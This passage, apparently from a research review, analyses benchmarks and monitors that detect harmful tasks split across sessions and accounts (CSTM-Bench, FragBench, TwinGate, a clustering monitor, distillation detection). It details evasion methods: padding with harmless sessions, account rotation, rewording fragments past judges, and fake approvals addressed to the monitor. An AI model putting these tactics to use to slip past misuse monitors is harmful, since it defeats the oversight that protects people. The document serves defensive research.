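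These tests involved steps within one session, but a service could store the same four items per account, since none of them requires the conversation's text. However, the designer has to decide in advance what to count. If a request in the fifth session reveals what the user wanted from the first, the service can't rescore the first session from a stored total of 0.1.

A written summary keeps more of the meaning. For rare, high-risk situations in ChatGPT, OpenAI uses a specially trained model to write safety summaries, which it describes as "short, factual notes about earlier safety-relevant context". They help when signs of distress or harmful intent appear in one conversation and a related request follows in another. They would probably help less against a decomposition attack, because the early pieces look ordinary when the model selects what to record.

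A vector preserves more information about a request than a single number does, but less than an excerpt. *TwinGate* (Sun, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that stores two vectors and a verdict for every request. One vector represents the request's literal meaning. The other comes from a network trained to place pieces of the same harmful task close together, even when their subjects differ. If a new request repeats an old one almost exactly, the system reuses the old verdict. Otherwise, it blocks the request if its second vector is close enough to that of any earlier request. The service can compare requests this way without keeping their text, but nobody can read the vectors to check whether a match makes sense.

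Selected excerpts and the full record both keep the user's words, so a model or a person can interpret an early request in light of a later one. The full record loses nothing, but it also contains all the padding.

### CSTM-Bench

*Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) tested whether a model detects attacks better from the full record or from selected messages. The benchmark, CSTM-Bench, covers 26 types of attack on AI agents, such as collecting credentials in small steps or working out a company's structure from many harmless questions. Each agent has a short written policy, and an attack is a sequence of sessions that leads to a violation of it.

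The benchmark has two splits of 54 scenarios each. Each split contains 26 attacks, one of each type, and 28 harmless scenarios. Half of the harmless scenarios are designed to resemble attacks, for instance with a long run of routine approvals followed by one more request. Each attack scenario has 22 to 40 messages, one per session, and on average about four of them belong to the attack.

In the dilution split, harmless sessions surround the attack, but at least one session in every attack looks suspicious by itself. To make the cross-session split, Claude Opus 4.7 rewrote the suspicious sessions to look like authorised work, keeping details such as file paths and web addresses. It stopped when a judge that read one session at a time no longer flagged them, or after six attempts. The judge still caught 14 of the 26 attacks, so only 12 attacks in this split are undetectable from any single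 session.

Azarafrooz compared that judge with two readers that combine sessions. One receives every message in chronological order, and the other receives up to 50 selected messages. All three use Claude Sonnet 4.6.

| Reader | Attacks caught, dilution | Attacks caught, cross-session | False alarms, ordinary scenarios | False alarms, attack-like scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 26 of 26 | 14 of 26 | 3 of 14 | 9 of 14 |
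| Full record | 23 of 26 | 13 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 7 of 14 |
| Up to 50 messages | 25 of 26 | 19 of 26 | 0 of 14 | 3 of 14 |

The false alarms are the same on both splits because the rewriting left the harmless scenarios unchanged. Azarafrooz reports "precision" of 57%, 75% and 89% for the three readers, but defines it as the share of harmless scenarios that raise no alarm. Under the usual definition, the share of alarms that are correct, precision is 68%, 77% and 89% on the dilution split and 54%, 65% and 86% on the cross-session split. Attacks make up nearly half of the test cases, so these figures would be far lower in real traffic, where attacks are rarer.

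The full record never filled more than 15% of the model's context window, so the reader had all the evidence when it missed attacks. In six attacks on the cross-session split, the judge still detected the attack from one session, but the full-record reader overlooked that session among the harmless-looking ones.

The reader given selected messages avoided most of this dilution. It caught 13 of the 14 attacks that remained visible in a single session, while the full-record reader caught 8. Of the 12 attacks that were not visible in any single session, it caught 6 and the full-record reader caught 5. Its advantage therefore came almost entirely from removing harmless material, and it was hardly better at connecting sessions that each looked harmless.

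To select messages, the system converts each one into a vector and measures its distance from examples of messages that comply with the agent's policy. It discards messages within a set distance and passes on the rest, most unusual first. No attack scenario has more than 40 messages, so the memory limit of 50 never forced the system to drop or merge any of them. The experiment therefore shows the benefit of filtering, but not what happens when the memory is full.

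The reader with selected messages also had a different prompt, which may account for part of its lead. It received the messages in order of unusualness instead of time, so the results don't show whether it would have flagged the attack before it was complete.

The benchmark's combined score is

0.7 × F1 + 0.3 × stability.

F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and Azarafrooz's version of precision. Stability is the share of the selected list that keeps its place when the system processes a new message. Higher stability can save computation because a model can reuse its earlier work for the unchanged beginning of a prompt.

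| Reader | F1, dilution | Combined, dilution | F1, cross-session | Combined, cross-session |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One session at a time | 0.727 | 0.809 | 0.554 | 0.688 |
| Full record | 0.812 | 0.868 | 0.600 | 0.720 |
| Up to 50 messages | 0.926 | 0.775 | 0.804 | 0.690 |

The full-record reader has the best combined score although it detects fewer attacks and raises more false alarms. It automatically gets a stability of 1 because it has no selected list. The reader with selected messages scored 0.444 for stability on the dilution split. Azarafrooz calls this an accounting artefact and uses F1 to compare the readers, which seems right.

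With 26 attacks per split, even large differences are uncertain. The 95% confidence interval is 54% to 86% for 19 catches out of 26, and 32% to 68% for 13 out of 26. Azarafrooz, the paper's only author, asks readers to treat every number as directional. The scenarios are synthetic, and Claude models did the rewriting and the judging.

Passing a user's words to a monitoring model also lets an attacker write text meant for the monitor. The benchmark includes attacks whose harmless-looking messages form an instruction to the monitor when the service joins them. In others, the attacker claims in a final session that the earlier ones were an authorised exercise. An attacker can't manipulate a stored number in this way. Azarafrooz argues that selecting messages avoids the problem, but a message addressed to the monitor would be unusual and so could easily be selected.

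### FragBench

*FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) links sessions by what agents do instead of what users write. Its attacks are based on public reports of 24 real cyber campaigns, including the espionage operation that Anthropic disclosed in 2025. In six of the campaigns, the attackers' use of language models is unconfirmed.

Claude Opus divided each campaign into 4 to 16 fragments, each sent to the model as a separate request with no shared context. A second program reworded the fragments until a judge reading them one at a time allowed each one, and the team checked in a sandbox that the fragments together still accomplished the original task. With 100 variations per campaign, this produced 25,400 fragments.

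The detectors build a graph in which each point is an event, either an agent's tool call or a result, and they link related events. Three kinds of link connect events within a session. Two others can connect events across sessions. One joins events that involve the same file, web address or computer, and the other joins events whose inputs are nearly identical.

Four graph neural networks, which combine information about an event and those up to two links away, reached F1 scores between 0.936 and 0.956. Three conventional classifiers scored between 0.878 and 0.905. F1 is the harmonic mean of recall and the share of flags that are correct.

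The conventional classifiers also received a summary of each event's direct neighbours, so the gap measures the benefit of using the graph more elaborately, rather than of using it at all. Mehta and colleagues don't report results for a detector without links between sessions, so it isn't clear how much of the performance depends on those links.

The scores also depend heavily on how common the attacks are. When the researchers tested one campaign at a time against all the harmless events, the best network's F1 ranged from 0.814 down to 0.063, with the lowest score for a campaign that had very few events. The network still classified 94.7% of events correctly in that test, but nearly all the events were harmless, so it must have flagged about 5% of them by mistake. An F1 of 0.063 means only about one flag in 30 was correct. The best conventional classifier flagged about 14% of the harmless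 events, so the graph networks substantially reduced false alarms.

A difference in how the team made the malicious and harmless records may have helped all the detectors. The malicious records came from fragments that an agent executed in the sandbox, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the harmless ones in full, including invented tool results. A detector might partly have learned to recognise invented records, for example from the size of the tool results, which is one of its inputs. Mehta and colleagues matched the sizes and several other properties but acknowledge that unmeasured differences may remain. They also trained and tested the detectors on variations of the same 24 campaigns, so the results don't show how well the detectors would recognise a new campaign.

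The links across sessions may be easier to find in this benchmark than in practice. To keep the fragments working together, the team usually had one fragment save its results in a file that the next one opened. An attacker who keeps the results outside the service and changes the names each time would leave no such trail. Mehta and colleagues note that new session identifiers and random file names can defeat every type of link except the one based on nearly identical inputs. They added that type for this reason but don't report how well it works against these tactics.

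### Padding with whole sessions

Any record that spans sessions eventually has to drop something, and attackers can exploit this with padding. In FragBench's design for continuous use, links expire after a time, and the index of files and addresses drops the entries that have gone unused the longest. An attacker can push older entries out of the index sooner by opening harmless sessions that mention many new files. If all users share one memory, ordinary traffic also pushes out old evidence.

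Keeping the latest items offers the least protection. If a service keeps only the latest 50 messages, an attacker can remove everything earlier by sending 50 harmless ones. Keeping a random sample is better but still weak. If the service keeps 50 out of 500 messages at random, there is a 47% chance that at least one of the first six steps of a task remains when the seventh arrives, and a less than 2% chance that at least three remain.

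The number of earlier pieces the monitor needs therefore matters. TwinGate keeps a vector for every request, so it avoids this loss while it has enough memory. Even so, when Sun, Li and colleagues required more matching earlier requests, its recall fell from 77% with one match to 73% with two and 51% with three, at a false positive rate below 0.2%. An attacker who can push some pieces out of a limited memory would lower recall further, especially when three matches are required.

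A service that keeps the highest-scoring items resists harmless sessions much better, because those sessions score too low to displace anything. The attacker's best response is to send harmless decoys that score high. This is risky if the score measures harm, since the decoys may trigger an alarm, but much safer if it measures how unusual a message is, as in CSTM-Bench. For example, a recipe sent to an agent that manages servers may look more unusual than a slightly odd request about servers. CSTM-Bench doesn't test such decoys, because its padding always fits the agent's job.

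Merging similar items limits the space that repetitive decoys can occupy. When the memory in CSTM-Bench is full, it merges the two entries with the smallest value of

(distance between them)² / (sum of their weights),

where the weight is higher for more unusual messages. This formula has an unfortunate side effect. Of two equally similar pairs, it merges the more unusual pair first, and the reader then receives only the text of the heavier message. Two related steps of an attack could end up as one entry while less suspicious messages keep their own places. Dividing by the weights was a choice, and multiplying by them instead would protect the most unusual entries.

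Harmless sessions can lower a CUSUM even if the service stores only a running total and never has to drop entries. The service could instead keep each session's highest CUSUM value and add up the account's five highest, a sum that harmless sessions could not lower. If the account threshold were 2.5, the attacker who puts three steps in each session would reach values of 1.2, 1.2 and 0.4, which add up to 2.8, and the last step would raise the alarm. An attacker who puts one step in each session would never get above 2.0.

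## Can a monitor connect work spread across accounts?

A per-account score restrains an attacker only while new accounts are hard to get. Each account that the service can't link to the others has its own allowance *h*, so with the earlier threshold of 1.5, a thousand such accounts can accumulate a total of almost 1,500 under a plain sum. If the attacker sends only one step from each account, no account has earlier steps to add to its score.

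A monitor can instead group requests by content, regardless of which account sent them. Pieces of one task often share a subject or vocabulary, so the monitor can add up evidence across a cluster of similar requests. But honest users with similar problems end up in the same cluster, and their odd messages add to the total too.

### Networks of fraudulent accounts

Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) shows that a well-funded group can get thousands of accounts. Distillation means training a weaker model on a stronger one's answers, and Anthropic's terms forbid competitors from doing this with its model Claude. The company accuses three Chinese AI developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax, of generating over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, or roughly 670 per account. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed's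 *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared.

The developers allegedly bought access from proxy services that resell it. One such service ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the distillation traffic with other customers' unrelated requests to make detection harder. This is topic mixing on a large scale, and the service presumably didn't need to make up the unrelated requests, since its other customers were already sending them. Whenever Anthropic banned an account, a new one replaced it.

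Much of the evidence Anthropic cites for linking the accounts came from outside the text of the requests, such as IP addresses, shared payment methods and coordinated timing. The text also helped, because variations of one prompt arrived tens of thousands of times across hundreds of accounts. Distillation requires this kind of volume, but a decomposition attack with seven steps may need only seven requests, which gives a monitor far less evidence.

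### The starting point: a buffer for each user

An earlier defence dealt with padding but still relied on accounts. In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (first released as *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries*), Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a set of biology and cybersecurity questions that safety-trained models refuse and weak models can't answer. They split these questions into innocuous pieces, did the same with questions on related subjects that the models answer freely, and tested whether a monitor could tell the two groups of pieces apart.

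The attacks were hard to detect from single prompts. Llama Guard, an open safety classifier, had an AUC of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance, and training it on examples of these attacks raised this to 0.76. The researchers then tried judging users instead of prompts. A rolling window of each user's latest prompts worked when every second prompt was harmful, but an attacker could push the harmful prompts out of the window by sending harmless ones.

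They fixed this by keeping each user's 30 highest-scoring prompts, however old, and having a language model judge them together. This raised the AUC from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama-3-70B, but only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the much smaller Llama Guard. Most of the benefit therefore depended on using a model that could relate the prompts to one another.

At 90% recall, between 81% and 87% of the buffer's flags were wrong. The paper calls these figures false positive rates, but in every row they equal one minus the precision, so they must be the share of flags that were wrong.

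That share hardly changed as the proportion of harmful prompts fell from one in ten to one in 4,000, but this may not mean that the monitor resists padding. Users in the experiment had at most 400 prompts each, so at one harmful prompt in 4,000, more than 90% of the harmful users would have sent no harmful prompts, and no monitor could have recognised them. If the figures come from histories of that length, precision probably held steady because the monitor was flagging almost everyone.

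The buffer also has to be tied to a stable identity. Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues concede that an attacker could rotate accounts. But they argue that this costs money and may itself look suspicious, and that stricter identity checks would make it more expensive.

### How the monitor groups requests

The monitor that Brown and colleagues published in 2026, a year after that benchmark and with several of the same researchers, attaches the buffer to a cluster of similar requests instead of a user. It processes each new request in six steps:

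1. **Local score.** A language model reads the request and the conversation so far and rates how suspicious they look, from 0 to 1. This is the standard monitor that a service would have anyway.
2. **Embedding.** Another model turns the same text into a vector.
3. **Nearest clusters.** The system compares the vector with the centre of each existing cluster. If no centre is close enough, the request starts a new cluster. Otherwise it joins the related clusters, and the nearest centre shifts to take account of it.
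4. **Buffer.** Each cluster keeps a list of suspicious contexts from different sessions, drops exact copies and sorts the rest by local score.
5. **Sum of the *k* highest scores.** The cluster qualifies for review when this sum passes a threshold and *k* earlier contexts each exceed a minimum score.
6. **Escalation.** A second language model reads the new request alongside the top *k* contexts and decides whether to allow it. This happens if the cluster qualifies, or if the request's own score is high but not high enough for an outright refusal.

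The third step makes the system fast enough for live traffic. Searching a million past requests for similar ones would take a million comparisons, and regrouping all of them after each new request would take on the order of a trillion. With 10,000 clusters, the monitor needs only 10,000 comparisons.

The monitor never refuses a request because of clustering alone. The second model is instructed to treat evidence from several sessions as much stronger than repetition within one, and to allow requests where the evidence is isolated, defensive or educational. An honest user's request can therefore still be allowed if it lands in a suspicious cluster. But the monitor can only refuse the current request, and the attacker keeps all earlier answers, so the review has to happen before the service provides the last piece the attacker needs.

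### Why the highest scores work better than an average

Harmless requests dilute a cluster's average even if the attacker sends none of them, so ordinary traffic on a busy service would dilute every large cluster. Suppose *k* is three and a cluster contains only three requests, each scoring 0.5. The average is 0.5 and the sum of the three highest scores is 1.5. If other users add 97 requests that each score 0.1, the average falls to 0.11, but the sum of the three highest stays at 1.5.

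The drawback is that large clusters, like long conversations, eventually collect enough mistaken scores to reach the threshold by chance. Clusters for popular subjects would therefore qualify for review almost permanently. The service would have to make extra model calls, but this would harm an honest user only if the second model also made a mistake.

Removing exact copies prevents one user's automated script from filling the top *k* places with the same message. Slightly different versions of a message still count separately, which is useful when an attacker is trying out variations but also allows a company whose employees all use the same template to fill the places.

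Padding might still affect the cluster's centre, which moves as new requests join. Enough harmless requests near one edge could pull the centre away from the suspicious ones, and the next piece of the attack might then start a new cluster.

### Tests in simulated traffic

In the test attack, a weaker model knows the objective and assigns tasks to stronger models in separate accounts. The weaker model solved none of ten difficult security exercises alone, but solved 37% to 40% of them with the stronger models' help, so the attack depends on the service. In a first comparison, a standard monitor nearly always caught a decomposition attack inside one conversation, but caught the distributed version only about 20% of the time. The monitor did better in the main tests, which used a wider set of tasks.

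Brown and colleagues inserted 50 attacks at random into recorded conversations with coding and web agents, and repeated this five times with fresh samples. Harmless conversations outnumbered harmful ones by either 10 to 1 or 100 to 1. Recall is the share of attacks in which the monitor refused at least one harmful request, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless conversations with a refusal.

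| Harmless traffic | Monitor | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | Across accounts | 81.1–87.2% | 2.35–3.09% |
| 10 times | Standard | 75.0% | 2.72% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 65.8% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Standard | 55% | 1.47% |
| 100 times | Across accounts | 85.0% | 4.30% |
| 100 times | Standard | 85.0% | 9.01% |

Reading across accounts helps. The strongest evidence is perhaps in the last two rows, where the new monitor catches the same share of attacks with less than half the false alarms. It also adds almost no delay for about 99% of requests, since these need only the local score and the comparison with cluster centres. The rest have to wait for the second model.

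The test counts an attack as caught after a single refusal, although the attacker might continue from another account. It also provides little evidence about the legitimate users most likely to be flagged. The harmless conversations came from ordinary software engineering and web tasks, while the monitor's policy forbade the kind of exploit exercises that security professionals practise on. Real penetration testers would send requests that fall into the same clusters as the attack.

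The false positive rates are still too high for general use. One stream had 272 harmful conversations and 27,200 harmless ones, so a rate of 1.47% means about 400 wrongful refusals, more than the number of harmful conversations. A real service would have far more than 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. Brown and colleagues say the monitor's advantage narrows as harmless traffic grows very large. The table doesn't show this, because its rows for the two traffic levels have different false positive rates.

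The paper also reports that the monitor catches attacks about 30% earlier. With 100 times as much harmless traffic, its measure of the slowest detections fell from 37.2 harmful steps to 25.4. However, this measure appears to be the 99th percentile, and it counts a missed attack as lasting its full length. Both monitors missed at least 15% of the attacks at the settings compared, so both figures probably describe attacks that were never caught. The drop is therefore better evidence of fewer missed long attacks than of earlier detection.

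### Two months of attacks on the monitor

The six testers who had two months with the monitor made more than 100,000 attacks on successive versions of it, in 2,985 sessions under 1,159 user identities. They worked on security exercises that the service's model could solve but their own weaker models generally couldn't. They could also erase the memory of their own copy of the monitor and start again.

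They found two weaknesses. The first was that superficial changes in names and vocabulary could mislead the embedding model, so that pieces of one attack ended up in several neighbouring clusters. Each cluster then held too little evidence to qualify for review, so the review came late. The same error occurs when a conversation's task is split across threads, but here the pieces can scatter across thousands of clusters. Brown and colleagues changed the monitor so that a request joins a set of related clusters instead of only the nearest one.

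The second weakness caused false alarms because ambiguous examples stayed in a cluster's memory too long and made later harmless requests look like part of a campaign. The fix was to remove duplicates, sort the remaining examples by suspiciousness and show the second model only the top *k*. This filters out weak evidence, but an old example with a high score stays in the top *k* until enough higher-scoring ones arrive. A service could give every example an expiry date, but a patient attacker could then wait for the examples to expire.

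The two repairs also conflict. Joining more clusters makes the monitor more likely to group the pieces of an attack together, but also more likely to group an honest user's request with someone else's suspicious one.

Some testers wrote text aimed at the second model, such as fake approvals and fake classifier results. The monitor caught 528 of these 644 sessions, or 82%. Azarafrooz's benchmark raised the same danger for any monitor that reads users' words. The monitor also caught all 29 sessions that split a task within one conversation, but with so few sessions, the true rate could be as low as 88%. Because the testers attacked several versions in turn, these figures probably don't describe the final version exactly.

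The monitor also helped against ordinary jailbreaks, which surprised the researchers. People who develop a jailbreak try many variations, often under different identities, and the variations fall into the same clusters. The monitor flagged harmful requests more often when other sessions contained more related activity. Additional text within the same conversation helped only up to about 8,000 tokens.

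This benefit depends on attackers leaving many traces. Six people making 100,000 attempts on a limited set of exercises produce an unusually dense record. An attacker who practises on another system first would leave far fewer traces. Brown and colleagues say that an attacker who works very hard at disguising the tasks can still hide evidence and complete part of the work.

### TwinGate

The pieces of a task don't always resemble one another. A question about electrical wiring and one about fertiliser may belong to the same plan, but a general-purpose embedding model would place them far apart. TwinGate, the system by Sun, Li and colleagues that keeps two vectors and a verdict for every request, tries to solve this with an embedding model trained to recognise shared purposes. It assumes the worst case for linking requests, in which all users' requests arrive in a single anonymous stream with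 no account data.

The researchers collected 8,681 harmful tasks that language models split into pieces, along with about 250,000 harmless tasks split in the same way and 600,000 unrelated harmless requests. They used about 80% of this collection for training. For a harmful request *i* with vector *z*ᵢ, the training process minimises

−(1/|*P*|) Σₚ log [ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ₚ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(*z*ᵢ·*z*ⱼ/τ) ].

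Here *p* runs over *P*, the other pieces of the same task in the training batch, and *j* runs over all other requests in the batch. The constant τ sets how strongly training concentrates on the closest vectors. The loss falls when the vectors for pieces of the same task move closer together and the vectors for other requests move away from them.

Harmless requests appear only in the denominator, so training pushes them away from harmful requests but doesn't pull them towards other harmless ones. Treating both kinds of request alike made performance collapse. Leaving the complete harmful tasks out of the training data also hurt performance, because pieces that looked unrelated then had no common point to cluster around.

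TwinGate blocks a request that matches an earlier one, even if the service allowed the earlier one. The first piece of a task gets through because there is nothing to match. TwinGate blocked at least one piece in 77% of the harmful tasks that were absent from its training data. The first block came on average at piece 2.65, so the attacker typically got one or two answers first. A monitor that read a fixed window of recent requests had a false positive rate above 10%, compared with less than 0.2% for TwinGate.

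That 0.2% applies to single requests, whereas Brown and colleagues count whole conversations. If the errors were independent, a user who sent 100 requests would have an 18% chance of at least one wrongful refusal. The rate could also rise as the service grows, because each stored request adds another chance of an accidental match. The test data were about a tenth of a collection of 3.6 million requests, which is small compared with a large provider's traffic.

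The harmless requests in the test were also easy, because they came from general collections of instructions and the researchers had removed any that a safety classifier flagged as unsafe. The test therefore contained few matched benign requests, such as one from an honest user who needs the second piece of a harmful task for some other reason and would look exactly like the attacker. Sun and colleagues later tested adapted versions of TwinGate and the clustering monitor with such requests, on accounts that the service couldn't link.

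### TwinGate's speed, memory and resistance to evasion

TwinGate uses two embedding models with about 400 million parameters instead of large language models. It handled over 1,700 requests a second on four graphics processors, compared with about 200 for monitors built on models with around seven billion parameters. It answered 99% of requests within 300 milliseconds, fast enough to run while the main model is still processing the prompt.

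Memory is the tighter limit. One 40-gigabyte processor can hold about six million vectors, which arrive in about an hour at 1,700 requests a second. To cover a longer period, TwinGate merges similar vectors and drops those that have gone unmatched the longest. Sun, Li and colleagues tested this against attackers who spaced their pieces as far apart as possible. Detection held up well when the memory could store 25% of the traffic, weakened at 15% and deteriorated badly at 10%. At 25%, six million vectors cover about four hours of traffic at full speed, so covering more time requires more hardware.

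The researchers also attacked TwinGate with CKA-Agent, a program that splits harmful tasks into pieces and adapts when a request fails. CKA-Agent succeeded 99% of the time without a defence and 9% with TwinGate. Rewording every piece raised its success rate to 16%. An attacker with a copy of the trained model, who could calculate which wordings to use, succeeded 18% of the time. When a harmful piece was surrounded by harmless text in the same request, the success rate was at most 10%.

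Trying more often didn't help the attacker in these tests. TwinGate stores failed requests too, so each failure adds another point near the attacker's purpose and makes the next piece easier to match. Sun, Li and colleagues turn this into an estimate. If each earlier piece rules out a fraction γ of the usable wordings, finding a wording for piece *i* takes at least on the order of

1/(1 − γ)^(*i* − 1)

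attempts. They conclude that splitting a task into many fine pieces becomes computationally intractable. For tasks of ordinary length, this depends heavily on γ. The seventh piece would take about nine attempts if γ were 0.3, which is no obstacle to a program, and about 1,400 if it were 0.7. The estimate also assumes that the pieces rule out wordings independently of one another.

### Finding accounts that move together

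Neither monitor was built for distillation, where no single request needs to look suspicious and there may be no harmful task to recognise. In *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) tested whether a service could still detect a distillation campaign from the text of the requests if every other way of linking the accounts had failed. Khilar used real ChatGPT conversations as the background traffic, treating each internet address as an account, and added 50 accounts controlled by one attacker. Each of these sent about as many requests as an ordinary user.

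The detector summarises each account's week as a vector that shows how its subjects differ from the previous month's traffic, then looks for groups of accounts that differ in the same way. On 17 weeks of data not used to design it, it caught simple campaigns in 86% to 100% of weeks, with false alarms in about 2%. In tests on the development data, monitors that judged accounts separately caught essentially none.

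When every account in the campaign padded its traffic with natural prompts, the first version's detection rate on the development data fell from 85% of weeks to between 21% and 24%. Harmless prompts bring an account's average closer to ordinary traffic, which shortens its vector but leaves its direction roughly the same. Khilar therefore rescaled all the vectors to the same length and compared only their directions. The revised detector caught padded campaigns in 50% to 96% of the 17 new weeks.

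How the monitor compares accounts matters as much as the rescaling. In another test, the attacker gave the most distinctive requests to five accounts. The first version flagged those five and missed the other 45, because it could flag an account simply for being unusual. The revised version leaves out how unusual each account is and uses only what the accounts have in common.

Ordinary users limit what any such detector can find, because students with the same homework or a company running the same script from several accounts also behave alike. A campaign stands out only if it is more distinctive than the most distinctive honest group that week. The detector raised an alarm in about 80% of weeks when 3 or 10 accounts evaluated a model on a public set of mathematics questions, as often as it did for distillation.

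Khilar proves a bound for the extreme case, in which an honest group behaves exactly like the campaign. If such a group appears in a share π of weeks, a test with a false alarm rate of α can catch the campaign in at most a share α/π of weeks. With false alarms in 1% of weeks and such a group in 10%, the limit is one week in ten. The proxy services in Anthropic's account come close to this case when they forward real customers' requests.

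A monitor can still detect a campaign that differs only slightly from honest traffic if the campaign lasts long enough. With a false-alarm probability of α, the best test needs about ln(1/α)/*D* weeks, where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between a week with the campaign and a week without it. For α = 1% and *D* = 0.5, that is about nine weeks. Hiding also reduced the attacker's gain. The campaigns that escaped every detector improved the copied model at most 42% as much as an undisguised campaign did.

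The results depend on the attacker controlling a large share of the accounts. The 50 accounts made up between 14% and 50% of those the detector compared at once, but they would be only 0.05% of a service with 100,000 accounts. At shares of 2.5% or less, Khilar found no detector that caught campaigns reliably without too many false alarms. When the attacker built up traffic slowly, this also corrupted the record of what was normal, and detection fell sharply for every version.

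Content was much more useful once other evidence had identified part of the network. Given 30% of a campaign's accounts, the method recovered 96% to 100% of them by looking for others that moved in the same direction. The test used a threshold chosen with knowledge of the data and assumed that the service knew the campaign's size, so a real investigation would do worse. Still, the result suggests that a service could sensibly use payment records or network data to find the first few accounts, then use the text of the requests to find the rest.

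## What is the best possible defence when accounts cannot be linked?

To link an attacker's requests across accounts, a monitor needs evidence such as similar wording, a shared payment method or coordinated timing. Sun and colleagues, who introduced the idea of linkable groups, asked what a service can still do when the attacker removes all such evidence. They calculated the best result any defence could achieve, then tested ten policies on a set of programming tasks.

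The best possible defence depends on whether honest users are recognisable and whether the attacker can retry. If honest users keep returning to the same accounts and the attacker gets only one attempt at each piece of a task, a defence can stop every attack while refusing fewer than one matched benign request in a hundred. If honest users look as new as the attacker and anyone can retry, no defence can keep both successful attacks and refused requests rare.

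### What the ideal defender knows

In this model, each request provides one piece of a task and arrives through a linkable group, usually an account. People using different accounts may combine their answers outside the service, where the service can't see it. An attack succeeds when people who share answers have together received every piece. The matched benign requests come from honest users who ask for the same pieces but won't combine them into the whole task.

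Sun and colleagues assume their ideal defender knows exactly which piece each request provides. No real monitor has this information, and Pramod and colleagues treat the set of harmful aims as unknowable in advance. Any limit on the ideal defender therefore applies to every real monitor that receives the same requests.

Suppose four new accounts each send one request on the same morning, and the four answers together would make a harmful program. The table gives two versions of what happened.

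| Time | Account | Piece requested | Version 1: who gets the answer | Version 2: who gets the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9:02 | New account 1 | A | The attacker | Programmer 1 |
| 9:10 | New account 2 | B | The attacker | Programmer 2 |
| 9:15 | New account 3 | C | The attacker | Programmer 3 |
| 9:31 | New account 4 | D | The attacker | Programmer 4 |

In the second version, the four programmers have never met, and each needs one piece for a separate project. The service has access only to the first three columns and the text of the requests, which are the same in both versions, so it makes the same decisions in both. If it allows all four requests, the attack in the first version succeeds. If it blocks the last one, it stops that attack but refuses an honest programmer in the second version, and the block doesn't reveal which version was true.

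Sun and colleagues prove that this also holds for anything the service can compute from the same record, including classifier scores, summaries, the model's internal activations or the text of a proposed reply. Checking a reply before sending it can help when the harm appears in the reply, but here the replies are identical too. The proof doesn't cover evidence from outside the record, such as payment data.

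Better retrieval of old requests has the same limit, because it doesn't help a defender establish whether one person will receive all the answers. In *Cross-Session Decomposition Attacks*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to find earlier requests that serve the same hidden task, even when their wording and subject differ. It found them more reliably than much larger embedding models did. This helps a real monitor recognise which requests belong together, but the ideal defender already has that information.

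### The price of stopping a one-attempt attack

Suppose an attacker needs pieces A, B and C, and asks for each once. During the attack, 10 honest users ask for A, 20 for B and 50 for C. Blocking every request for A stops the attack but also refuses 10 honest users. Blocking B or C instead would also stop it, but would refuse 20 or 50. Blocking a second piece would refuse more honest users without giving any more protection.

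The defender can also block all requests for A in only some campaigns, chosen at random. If it does so in 40% of them, it refuses four honest users on average, and 60% of attacks succeed. No other strategy stops more attacks without refusing more honest users on average. The defender can't tell the 11 requests for A apart, so to block the attacker's request with a probability of 40%, it must on average block the ten honest ones with the same probability.

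For several tasks at once, the lowest attack success rate that any defender can guarantee is

max{0, 1 − *B*/*D*}.

*B* is the number of matched benign requests that the defender expects to block during a campaign. *D* is the sum, over all tasks, of the number of matched benign requests for each task's least requested piece. In the example, *D* is 10. If there were a second task whose least requested piece had 30 matched requests, *D* would be 40, and a budget of four would leave attackers a success rate of 90% on either task. Using the whole budget on the first task would reduce its rate to 60% but leave the second unprotected. The formula applies to the task with the highest success rate.

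The result rests on several assumptions:

- The attacker gets one attempt at each piece, and the listed pieces are the only way to complete a task.
- No matched benign request counts towards more than one piece or task.
- The defender knows which piece of each task has the fewest matched benign requests.
- Given everything the defender can see, the attacker's request is equally likely to be any of the requests for that piece. Sun and colleagues call this role exchangeability.

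The defender's best strategy is to decide at random, once per campaign, whether to block, and to apply that decision to every task. Suppose the defender blocks with a probability of 50% and the attacker needs only one of two tasks to succeed. The attacker then succeeds in 50% of campaigns, compared with 75% if the defender decides separately for each task.

Their data set has 91 tasks, 365 pieces and 11,393 matched benign requests, and its *D* is 1,998. Stopping every attack therefore means refusing 17.54% of the matched requests. If each piece attracted 32 times as many benign requests, the service would refuse 32 times as many, but the percentage would stay the same. The percentage falls if several tasks need the same piece, because blocking that piece protects all of them. When Sun and colleagues made 80% of the pieces shared, it fell to 13.41%.

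A defender who wants to stop as many tasks as possible on average can start with the tasks that resemble few honest users' requests. Disrupting a quarter of the tasks this way means losing only 2.23% of matched benign requests, but it leaves the other three quarters undisrupted.

### Why honest users' accounts matter

The 17.54% applies when every honest request comes from a new account. If a software company has been asking for piece A every week, its account has a history that the attacker's new account lacks. The defender can then refuse the first request for A from any new account and allow requests from accounts it already knows.

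In the most favourable case, the requests are the same as before, but all honest requests for a given piece come from one lasting account. The rule then refuses only that account's first request for one chosen piece per task. It refuses 91 of the 11,393 matched requests (0.80%) and still stops every one-attempt attack.

Sun and colleagues also tested cases between these extremes by randomly assigning the honest requests to accounts in 800 different ways. When the rule could refuse no more than 1% of honest requests, the median attack success rate was about 80%, ranging from 36% at the 5th percentile to 91% at the 95th. The same limit on refusals can therefore provide very different amounts of protection, depending on how honest customers use their accounts.

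New users bear most of the burden of this rule. Friedman and Resnick describe a similar arrangement for the internet in *The Social Costs of Cheap Pseudonyms*. When anyone can easily get a new identity, people can still cooperate if newcomers "pay their dues" by accepting poor treatment from those with established reputations. In an AI service, these dues would take the form of refusals, even for a first-time user with an urgent and legitimate need.

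### What changes when the attacker can try again

To stop an attacker who can retry, the defender has to block every attempt at a piece. Honest users also try again after a refusal, and a defender who can't tell them from the attacker has to keep refusing them too.

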